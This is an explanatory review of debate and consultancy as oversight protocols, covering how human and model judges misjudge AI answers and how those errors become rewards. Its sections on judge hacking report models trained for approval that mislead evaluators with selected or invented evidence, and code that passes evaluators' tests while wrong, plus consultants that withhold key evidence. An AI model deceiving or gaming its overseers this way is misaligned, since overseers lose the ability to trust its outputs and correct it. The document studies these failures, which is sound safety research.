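# How overseers misjudge AI answers in debate and consultancy, and how this distorts measured reward hacking

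## What overseers estimate in debate and consultancy

Debate and consultancy are procedures in which an overseer, or judge, checks the work of an AI system that knows more or reasons better than the overseer does. The overseer is a person or a weaker AI model. In consultancy, one AI argues to the overseer for one answer, while in debate, two AIs argue against each other. The overseer then estimates how good an answer is, and developers can use that estimate as a training reward for the AI that gave the answer. The estimate is useful only to the extent that it tracks the answer's true score, which is its quality by a standard the overseer does not see, such as an answer key.

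Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. They observed that people can demonstrate some tasks, and that there are others they cannot perform but can recognise when an AI performs them well, such as a robot's backflip. In harder cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to find. A second AI could then point out a flaw, the first could point out a flaw in that objection, and so on until they reach a statement simple enough for the person to judge. In the paper's zero-sum game, both AIs see the question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human picks the winner.

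The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. An example from arithmetic shows why it might hold. If one debater misstates how many primes lie below some huge number, it must also misstate the count for the lower or upper half of the range. The opponent identifies the false half, the debater has to split that half too, and this repeats until the judge has a single number to test. With perfect players and a judge capable only of quick checks, debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE (roughly, whatever a computer can work out with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes). A judge who reads one AI's argument can settle only questions in NP, those whose answers have a quickly checkable proof. The 2018 paper offers this as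 an analogy, and it assumes a judge who never errs on the final check, which isn't true of real judges.

### One wrong answer in three settings

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives an example of an error that a judge missed. A school maths question asks how many pictures three people drew altogether if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. A small language model correctly works out 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

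The judge in this case, a larger model (Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters), saw only the problem and the written solution, without the answer key, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang converted its response into a score between 0 and 1. The result was 0.82, high enough to count as acceptance, for an answer whose true score is 0.

Wang's experiment did not test the other protocols, but the same answer can illustrate them. In consultancy, the judge reads the problem, the solution and a defence by the solution's author, whom it can question in some versions. The author might carefully explain the correct values, Peter's 8 and Quincy's 28, and pass quickly over the faulty addition. The judge still reports how likely it is that 31 is correct, but all the added material comes from the side that gains if the judge accepts the answer.

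In debate, a critic also reads the problem and the solution, and writes an objection. A good objection is short. For example, it might point out that 8 and 28 already make 36, so the total cannot be 31. The judge still has to estimate whether 31 is correct, but can do so by checking that one addition. A critic can also mislead the judge. If the author had given the correct answer, 41, a critic who gains whenever the judge rejects an answer could have objected that the wording allows for pictures that two children drew together, and the judge would have had to recognize this as a quibble.

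Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this form of debate for the training runs in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The author and the critic each reason in text that neither the judge nor the opponent sees, then write a visible response. The critic's word limit is between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. In a longer version, the author reads the critique and writes a rebuttal, and the judge gets all three texts. In every version, the judge is told to base the verdict on the author's original final answer, so a clever rebuttal is not supposed to make up for a wrong answer.

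Answers and defences are less distinct than these descriptions suggest. In the same study's answer-only baseline, the author's instructions mention a judge who "must be convinced" and may be less capable than the author. A solution written for that judge contains some advocacy before any consultancy begins.

### Who chooses the position

The protocols also differ in whether the AI picks the answer it argues for. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used assigned positions. Human judges answered a question about a short story they had not read, choosing between one right and one wrong option. In debate, two experts who had the story defended one option each. In consultancy, a single expert defended one option, which was right half of the time, and the judge could question the expert and decide when to stop. If the pictures problem were set up this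 way, the judge would see both 31 and 41 and divide its belief between them.

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this common training method, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their scores, and the first model trains on the second model's scores. If people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not its outputs are true. Assigned consultancy deliberately creates this situation by forcing the consultant to be dishonest on half of all questions.

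Assigning answers also makes consultancy look bad compared with debate, because half the consultants must argue for an answer they would reject, whereas an ordinary model asked a maths question argues for the answer it thinks is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend. They reused the assigned consultancies in which the consultant happened to be defending the answer it gave when asked directly, rather than running new conversations. Their open debate treats one debater, the protagonist, the same way, while an antagonist argues for the opposite answer whether or not the protagonist is right.

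That still requires someone to argue against the truth whenever the protagonist is correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this requirement. A proposer writes its own solution and argues for it, and a critic decides whether to agree or disagree, so both can win or both can lose. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a web article on these experiments, letting the critic choose gives the fairest comparison with open consultancy. Each side speaks in two rounds, without seeing what the other writes in the same round. A shorter variant drops the rebuttals and gives the judge only the solution and the critic's opening. Without rebuttals, the judge in consultancy sees only the answer, as Wang's judge does.

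The 2026 training runs of Kenton and colleagues also have an open author, but the critic's incentive is fixed. If the judge gives the author a reward of *r*, the critic gets 1 − *r*. Most runs used a prompt that told the critic to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions, but the critic still got a higher reward when the judge rejected them.

Whether positions are assigned or open changes what the overseer is estimating. With assigned positions, each option has a 50% chance of being right before anyone speaks, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right on half of the questions. With open positions, the baseline is the AI's own accuracy. A judge who believed everything from a model that solves 74% of its problems would score 74% without contributing anything. Accuracy figures from assigned and open protocols are therefore not comparable.

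### Why the test questions have known answers

Debate is intended for tasks that have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues list summarising long documents or a coding agent's record of its work, open-ended research, and trade-offs between values. Without a key, people have to rely on an overseer and can't tell whether the overseer is right. Experimenters therefore use tasks that do have a key and hide it from the judge. In the debate and answer-only runs, they also keep the key out of the reward and use it only to measure the results. Elasky and colleagues, who are interested in research planning and experimental design, chose competitive programming, where tests determine whether a program is correct, and ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, where a submission has to match a hidden grid exactly.

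The experimenters must also make the judge weaker than the AI it judges. Michael and colleagues withheld the story from the judge. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, and a debater could write at most 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of verbatim quotation that the judge knew to be genuine. Most of the studies with model judges show the judge everything and use a less capable model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the judge in the 2026 training runs, solves 66.7% of the validation problems on its own, so it would be judging answers to about a third of them without being able to solve the problem itself.

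An answer key checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning gets full marks. The software that extracts the final answer also makes mistakes. Wang checked 300 answers that judges had accepted and the key had marked wrong, taken from runs in which the model's output format had drifted, and found that 5.7% had been marked wrong because of software errors. A larger concern is that error rates from maths and code may well understate how often judges err on open-ended work. Mathematical arguments have a clear standard of correctness, and Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones where there is no such standard.

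### The forms an estimate takes

An overseer can state a probability for each answer. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human judges did this on every turn, for example giving 70% to one option and 30% to the other. To encourage the judges to state what they believed, the researchers ranked them by a logarithmic score, which is the base-2 logarithm of the probability a judge gave the correct option. The score is 0 when a judge is completely confident in the correct option, and it falls without limit as the probability given to that option approaches zero.

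Suppose a judge privately thinks there is a 70% chance that 41 is right. The table gives the score for four possible reports and the average score the judge should expect from each, given that belief.

| Reported probability of 41 | Score if 41 is right | Score if 31 is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.88 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −1.10 |
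| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −2.00 |

A judge maximises their expected score by reporting their true belief. If the judge believes *q* and reports *r*, the expected score is *q* log *r* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *r*), which is highest at *r* = *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. A more obvious rule, which awards the judge the probability placed on the right option, lacks this property because a judge who is 70% confident would score 0.58 on average by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%. Michael and colleagues also deducted 0.05 for every extra round, about what a judge gains by moving from 70% to 72.5% on the correct option, so that judges would stop once further argument was no longer informative. The scoring rule removes the incentive to misreport a belief but doesn't make the belief accurate, so a judge convinced by a bad argument will still report an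 inaccurate probability.

Many model judges give only a verdict, either correct or incorrect, or the name of the winning side. A finer estimate can be computed from the model's logits, the raw scores it assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it writes one. Wang subtracted the logit of "No" from the logit of "Yes" and passed the difference through a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1, with two constants fitted to answers from before training so that the result could serve as a probability. This calculation produced the 0.82. To turn the probability into a verdict, Wang set a threshold for each pairing of judge and model at the point where 80% of the correct answers would pass.

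Kenton and colleagues instead asked their 2026 judge for eight verdicts and averaged them. If six of the eight votes favour the author, the author's reward is 0.75. Averaging reduces random variation. If a judge accepts a given answer 82% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.38 for a single vote and 0.14 for the mean of eight. Averaging does not reduce errors that the votes share. For the answer 31, the mean settles near 0.82 and never approaches 0, however many votes the judge casts.

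Human feedback for RLHF often comes as ratings on a scale or as rankings. A rating can be too high or too low only if someone supplies a true rating on the same scale to compare it with. A ranking of two answers gives only their order, so it can put the wrong one first but cannot overrate both.

### Bias, calibration and error rates

Estimation bias is the overseer's estimate minus the true score, averaged over many answers, including right ones. It is positive when the overseer overrates answers on average. For the answer 31, the difference is 0.82 − 0 = 0.82.

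A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. For example, 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are right. One confident mistake does not show that a judge is miscalibrated, since 18 in every 100 answers rated at 0.82 should be wrong. A perfectly calibrated judge can also be useless. If 60% of answers are right and it rates every answer at 60%, its bias is zero, but its ratings do not help anyone tell which answers to trust. Calibration also depends on which answers are being judged. Wang fitted the two constants before training, but the answer 31 comes from training step 57, when the model was writing somewhat different kinds of answers.

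Two rates describe an overseer's errors on yes/no verdicts. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Many papers call these the false positive and false negative rates. Elasky and colleagues regard false acceptance as more damaging in training, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is good enough, while false rejection only withholds a reward the model deserved.

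If *p* is the share of right answers, the two rates determine how often the judge says yes:

$$\text{acceptance rate} = (1 - \text{false rejection rate}) \times p + \text{false acceptance rate} \times (1 - p)$$

Before training, Wang's judge had a false acceptance rate of 22% on this model's answers, with the threshold chosen to give a false rejection rate of 20%. If the share of right answers, *p*, is 50%, the judge accepts 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 51% of all answers. If the acceptance rate then rises to 66%, *p* may have risen to 76% with the judge's error rates unchanged, or *p* may have stayed at 50% while the judge's false acceptance rate rose to 52%. Someone who sees only the judge's verdicts cannot tell which happened.

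The bias of a yes/no judge follows from the same identity. It is the acceptance rate minus *p*, which equals the false acceptance rate times (1 − *p*), minus the false rejection rate times *p*. In the example before the climb, the bias is 0.11 − 0.10, or one percentage point, although the judge gets 21 of every 100 verdicts wrong. Because errors in the two directions cancel, a small bias is weak evidence of a good judge.

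Plain accuracy misleads as well, since a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate when 90% of the answers are right. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for their 2026 judge. Let *a* be the number of right answers it accepts, *b* the wrong answers it rejects, *c* the wrong answers it accepts and *d* the right answers it rejects. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ab - cd}{\sqrt{(a+d)(b+c)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

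The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. For 100 answers in the example, the counts at the start are 40, 39, 11 and 10, which give an MCC of 0.58. If the acceptance rate climbs because the judge has become easier to fool, the MCC drops to 0.30. If it climbs because the model has improved, the MCC still falls slightly, to 0.52, even though neither error rate has changed, so small changes in the MCC should be interpreted with care. Elasky and colleagues prefer macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two. They do so for a similar reason. Consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer, and under accuracy a judge would get credit for agreeing by default.

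### From estimate to reward

A wrong estimate does more damage in the training runs than when it only informs a reader, because it determines which answers the AI will give next. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model being trained) writes several answers to a problem, each answer is scored, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Wang drew eight answers per problem and compared each answer's score with the group's average. If the answer 31 gets 0.82 while the other seven average 0.60, the policy becomes more likely to give answers like 31. Best-of-*n* selection has a similar effect without any training, because it draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest estimate.

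Reward hacking means raising the score an AI is optimised for by exploiting errors in the scoring, without the intended gain in quality. This is called judge hacking when the errors are the overseer's. It requires no intention to deceive, because even a model that has never represented the judge will drift towards whatever the judge overrates if the judge's estimate is its reward. Every judge makes some mistakes before training starts, so a single accepted mistake is not yet hacking. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore counts a type of wrong answer as exploited only when the share of outputs that are wrong, accepted and of that type is at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations.

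## How human overseers' estimates go wrong

Human judges in the story-question experiment of Michael and colleagues chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student. Because the stories were fiction, the judges had almost no prior knowledge to use, and in 91% of debates they initially gave the right answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The researchers estimated that the best attainable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were arguable. The difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the team added consultancy months after it began collecting debates, with a partly different set of participants.

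Most of the judges' errors in consultancy came from accepting wrong options. When a human consultant defended the wrong option, judges accepted it 40% of the time. If right and wrong consultants were equally common, as the design intended, an overall accuracy of 74% means that judges rejected a right option only about 12% of the time. They therefore accepted about 64% of all the options that consultants defended, although only 50% of those options were right, which is an estimation bias of about 14 percentage points.

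With GPT-4 as the consultant, the bias went the other way. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong option and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. The 2023 version of GPT-4 lied clumsily. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who caught it in a lie were sure of the answer, but always had some doubt when it was honest. So judges can be too suspicious of a weak adviser as well as too trusting of a strong one, though the strong adviser is the one that matters for oversight.

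The judges' stated confidence also didn't match their accuracy. The average gap (the expected calibration error) was 0.11 for final judgments in human debates and 0.17 in human consultancies. Above 90% confidence, judges were overconfident in both settings. Below that, they were underconfident in debate and overconfident in consultancy.

Judges of human consultancies averaged a logarithmic score of −1.24, worse than the −1.00 they would have received for reporting 50% at the start and stopping. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% confidence would have averaged −0.83, and the length penalty for four rounds would have lowered that by at most 0.20. The remaining shortfall of about 0.2 comes from judges being confident in cases they got wrong. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89.

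### Evidence the judge never sees

Michael and colleagues reviewed every human session that ended in a mistake, about 25 each in debate and consultancy, and tagged the causes. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultancies revealed more of the story than debates did, an average of 5.8% against 3.5%, but judges still did worse in them because the consultant choosing the passages had a reason to leave some out.

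Mistakes in debate had other causes, and one session could have several. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater made. Judges also ended a quarter of the mistaken debates too soon, after a single round, before either side could answer the other's opening statement.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with AI debaters and more judges, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept 21, selecting them without using the answer key, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model picked the most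 persuasive. Sessions lasted three rounds, and in some the judge could question the AIs.

These judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. On a separate batch of questions, people who saw only the question and the two options were right 60% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo, which also judged without access to the story, was right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% unaided. Consultants defended right and wrong options equally often in this calculation, so with 54% accuracy the model judge accepted right options only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 56 points for the human judges.

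Khan and colleagues examined the causes of 161 wrong judgments, out of 953 in the main test. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, judges failed to extract key evidence. In another 14%, they agreed with the consultant even though it offered no plausible evidence. The researchers explain that questioning a consultant so often fails because a judge who asks for contrary passages and gets none cannot tell whether the consultant is hiding them or they don't exist. In debate, 67% of the mistakes involved poor use of evidence by the debater defending the right answer. Letting the judge ask questions made no difference to accuracy in debate.

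People judging debates were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than they claimed to be. Their confidence also helped predict whether they were right. In debates without questions from the judge, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those. People were less well calibrated in consultancy. GPT-4-Turbo, by contrast, was overconfident in every protocol, on the same transcripts the people had read. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the labels of the two answers, and in a quarter of cases it did so while remaining more than 98% confident. It also favoured longer arguments and gave some weight to quotations the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

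An ablation with the model judge is the closest test of whether missing evidence causes mistakes. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy. When they removed the arguments and left only the quotations, accuracy was higher than with arguments and quotations together. Nobody ran this comparison with human judges. For them, moving from consultancy to debate changes two things at once, because an opponent supplies missing passages and also gives the judge a reason to doubt the first speaker. The mistake counts suggest that the missing passages matter more, but those counts depend on how the researchers read each transcript.

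In consultancy, judges made more mistakes when the consultant was more skilled. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive consultants, the selection helped those defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, and the model judge's accuracy fell. Selecting debaters the same way raised its accuracy. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern with human judges, who were more accurate with skilled human speakers than with GPT-4 in debate, but less accurate in consultancy.

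### Trust in a lone adviser

In both experiments, the adviser was wrong half of the time by design, and judges had no independent way to check its answers. In two studies in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead let the AI choose its own answers, as in open consultancy, and it was right on 75% of the questions. They told participants that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In one of the two studies, they also gave participants an independent way to check the answers.

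In the first study, 192 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first estimate, talked with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked (the median was about seven minutes a question) and then revised their estimate. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by adopting the AI's answer every time.

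When the AI's answer was right, participants' log-odds that it was right rose by 1.51 on average, enough to move someone from 50% to 82%. When it was wrong, they still rose by 0.80, enough to move someone from 50% to 69%. Participants could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree, but wrong answers still persuaded them on average. Some of their success was luck. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which the participant ended up right although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 had argued for the right answer at some point. In 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies, which would fail against an AI that stayed consistent.

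Half of the participants first read two arguments by GPT-4, one for each answer, much like a one-round debate. This made them defer less to the AI, with their log-odds moving towards its answer by 1.07, compared with 1.60 in the other group. They were more accurate on questions where the AI was wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Over all questions, there was no significant gain, and their Brier score (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better) was worse, at 0.376 against 0.329. If an adviser is right three times out of four, a protocol that lowers trust in all its answers makes people less accurate on the many right ones, which offsets part of the gain on the few wrong ones.

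In the second study, participants could check the AI's answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, selected after a trial task, to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list of research questions from GPT-4 meant to help them test its answer. The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to guide a layperson's research well.

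Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even on questions the AI had got wrong. This was also true in a second wave of the study, where they earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Their scores were also close together. A participant who always copied the AI would have got 36 of the 48 questions (75%) right. The group without research lists averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, or about two questions. Ten other people who worked without any AI averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of those ten scored higher than all 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers.

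Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who finds support for any one claim in the AI's reasoning may take it as support for the conclusion. There is good reason to suspect bias, because someone who interprets evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in a false claim by investigating it. However, the questions the AI got wrong were not a random sample. If easily found sources also tend to mislead people on those questions, participants would have grown more confident in the wrong answer even without seeing the AI's. Only ten people worked without AI, which is too few to distinguish between these explanations.

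The same paper also casts doubt on a more hopeful result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data for factual questions and found that participants did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This is consistent with participants answering from memory when they could and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy worked because people knew some things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

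### Prior belief

Michael and colleagues used fiction so that judges would have no prior beliefs, and noted that they had not tested judges with strong existing views. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people do have views. They screened 650 people on Prolific and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs and half with sceptical ones. The judges rated 121 factual claims as true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They gave an answer and a confidence level, went through three rounds with one copy of GPT-4o (consultancy) or two (debate), and answered again. The consultant's position was assigned at random.

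Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with nearly the same gain for mainstream judges and sceptics. In consultancy, overall accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%, but it fell from 63.4% to 55.9% among mainstream judges and rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, which was not statistically significant. The later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports a 4 to 10% advantage for debate across the two subjects.

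The breakdown by the judge's first answer is more informative than the averages because it separates the adviser's effect from the effect of what the judge already thought. The percentages in the last column follow from the before-and-after accuracies that Rahman and colleagues report.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant defended | Sessions | Judge ended on the consultant's side |
|---|---|---|---|
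| Right | The right answer | 135 | 90% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 81% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 75% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 51% |

Judges' prior beliefs clearly affect their final answers. When a consultant defended a wrong answer, judges who already held that answer ended up agreeing in 81% of sessions, while judges who started with the right answer still gave it up in 51%. Judges who met an opposing consultant changed sides in about 60% of sessions, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggers resistance.

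Adding up the rows shows that judges accepted 63% of the wrong answers that consultants defended and rejected 16% of the right ones. They sided with the consultant in 73% of sessions, although it was right in only 49%, a bias of 24 percentage points. Judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 accepted 71% of wrong answers, while sceptics accepted 53%. The two groups had started with similar accuracy, so their views on COVID-19 do not obviously explain this difference. Sceptics may have been less inclined to believe an AI that speaks with authority. If so, the apparent effect of prior belief is partly an effect of trust.

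Judges were overconfident in both protocols, especially when they claimed more than 80% confidence. Their Brier score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. On the usual definition for a yes/no question, a judge who always reports 50% scores 0.25, so the judges in consultancy would have scored better by doing that. Mainstream judges who stayed wrong also became more confident, by about twice as much after a consultancy as after a debate.

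Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, made participants' prior beliefs part of the design. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. In each condition, roughly half of the participants held a correct general belief about the topic (for example, that supersonic aircraft have existed) and half held a mistaken one. The 507 participants, again from Prolific, were split across five conditions. Each judged only one session, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater or consultant.

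Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). After consultancy it stayed roughly the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after), while judges grew more confident. The result supports debate, but less firmly than the title suggests. The percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy, and a final difference of 9 points between groups of that size could easily be chance. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not far above guessing. As in Khan and colleagues' experiment, confidence helped to identify the better judgments. Among everyone who had read a debate on the topic they were asked about, including those who went on to discuss it in groups, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% for those at least 75% confident.

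Comparisons with AI judges need similar care. When the models had no instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, a decline that was not quite significant, while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. The two larger models ended well above the human judges but benefited less from debate, probably because they already knew many of the facts. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold false beliefs. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. The instructions told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons, so a model that kept its false belief may have been staying in character rather than resisting persuasion.

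### Answers trained for human approval

None of these studies trained the AI on the verdicts of the people judging it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests how training a model for approval affects human judgment. It used two small models of the time, one for questions about stories and one for programming problems, and compared people's evaluations of each model before and after training. The story model chose one of two answers and argued for it, which makes the task a form of open consultancy. The 35 evaluators had the full passage this time, but only three minutes to decide. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases.

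Training the models directly on these people's verdicts would have been too expensive, so they were trained on substitutes. One version of the story model learned from a reward model that imitated earlier human judgments of such answers, and another from a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. For programming, Wen and colleagues observed that evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

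After training, the models were right barely more often, but people approved of their answers more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three cases. The false acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second, and by 18.3 points for programs. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot come from the model failing different problems. With the first reward model, people's overall error rate rose by 15.6 points while approval rose by 6, which implies that they also rejected more right answers than before. In the other two cases, nearly all of the additional errors were false acceptances.

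The trained story model defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for, and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. Evaluators also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, but this is only a rough indication because the payment scheme was designed to discourage them from answering 50%. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence ratings as probabilities.

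This is judge hacking with people as the judges, even though the model optimised a stand-in for them. Whether it would happen in debate is an open question. The human debate experiments can't settle it, because none of them trained its debaters on human verdicts. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the danger.

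### Paid participants and expert overseers

Most of these judges were laypeople working quickly. Rahman and colleagues' participants spent about 11 minutes on each claim, and those in Wen and colleagues' story task had three minutes. More time and better incentives would probably reduce some errors, such as ending debates after one round. They are less likely to remove deference to an adviser, which persisted in Recchia and colleagues' second study despite 20 minutes of research per question and a bonus for correct answers.

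Judges differ enough in accuracy that choosing them carefully would matter. In Michael and colleagues' study, the two best judges got all 36 of their debates right, and everyone in the better half scored at least 90%. Khan and colleagues found that judges differed most when facing a consultant who defended a wrong answer, and much less in debate. When they combined several judges' verdicts on the same debate, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Many of the errors in debate were therefore particular to one judge or one transcript.

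Expertise could reduce an overseer's errors or increase them. An expert depends less on the adviser for evidence and can notice that something is missing. But an expert is also more likely to start with a firm opinion, and Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong adviser can keep a judge who already agrees more easily than it can persuade one who doesn't. None of the studies used recognised specialists as judges, so this remains a guess. In the studies with stories, the AI's only advantage was access to a text that the judge could not read. An expert overseeing a more capable AI may have every document and still be unable to follow the AI's reasoning.

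The engineering and computer science students in Wen and colleagues' study come closest to that situation. They had relevant training, the complete program and the means to run it, but their false acceptance rate still rose once the model had been trained against the kind of tests they tended to write. They had only ten minutes and the model was small, so the increase may be larger or smaller for professional reviewers, who would test more thoroughly but also face far more capable models.

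## How model overseers' estimates go wrong

Model judges are cheap enough to test on many tasks. Khan and colleagues had mainly used one task, questions about stories that the judge could not read. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues covered nine tasks with 128 questions each, and took about five million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the consultants and debaters, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. All four models are now obsolete, so the kinds of errors the study found are more useful than its measurements of the judges' accuracy.

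In three of the tasks, the judge could not see the article in question and relied on passages the AIs quoted from it. Five others covered maths, logic, science and general knowledge. In these, the judge saw everything the AIs saw and was at a disadvantage only if it was less capable than they were. The last task combined text and images. When the AIs were assigned the answers they argued for, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all three types of task.

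Debate looked weaker when compared with judges answering alone. It helped most judges when the article was hidden, but they did even better when they could just read the article. On the five tasks where nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 was slightly more accurate after a debate than alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini Pro 1.5, were both less accurate after a debate.

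Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged, 12 about logic puzzles and 12 about common misconceptions. In 11 of the logic debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In six of the misconception debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer. Many of the mistakes that human judges made about stories came from missing evidence, but Gemini often had the decisive argument and failed to use it.

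### Following a consultant that chooses its answer

When Gemini Pro 1.5 chose which answer to defend, it was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. A judge that accepted every answer would have an estimation bias equal to the share of wrong answers, or 12, 16 and 29 percentage points on the three types of question. In open debate, judges caught many more of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of its right ones.

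Judges also accepted wrong answers more readily when the consultant had chosen them than when the researchers had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the questions on which consultants choose wrong answers are harder than average. An assigned wrong answer can be one the consultant would never have chosen, and a judge may easily recognize that it is wrong. Experiments with assigned answers may therefore understate how often judges accept a model's genuine mistakes.

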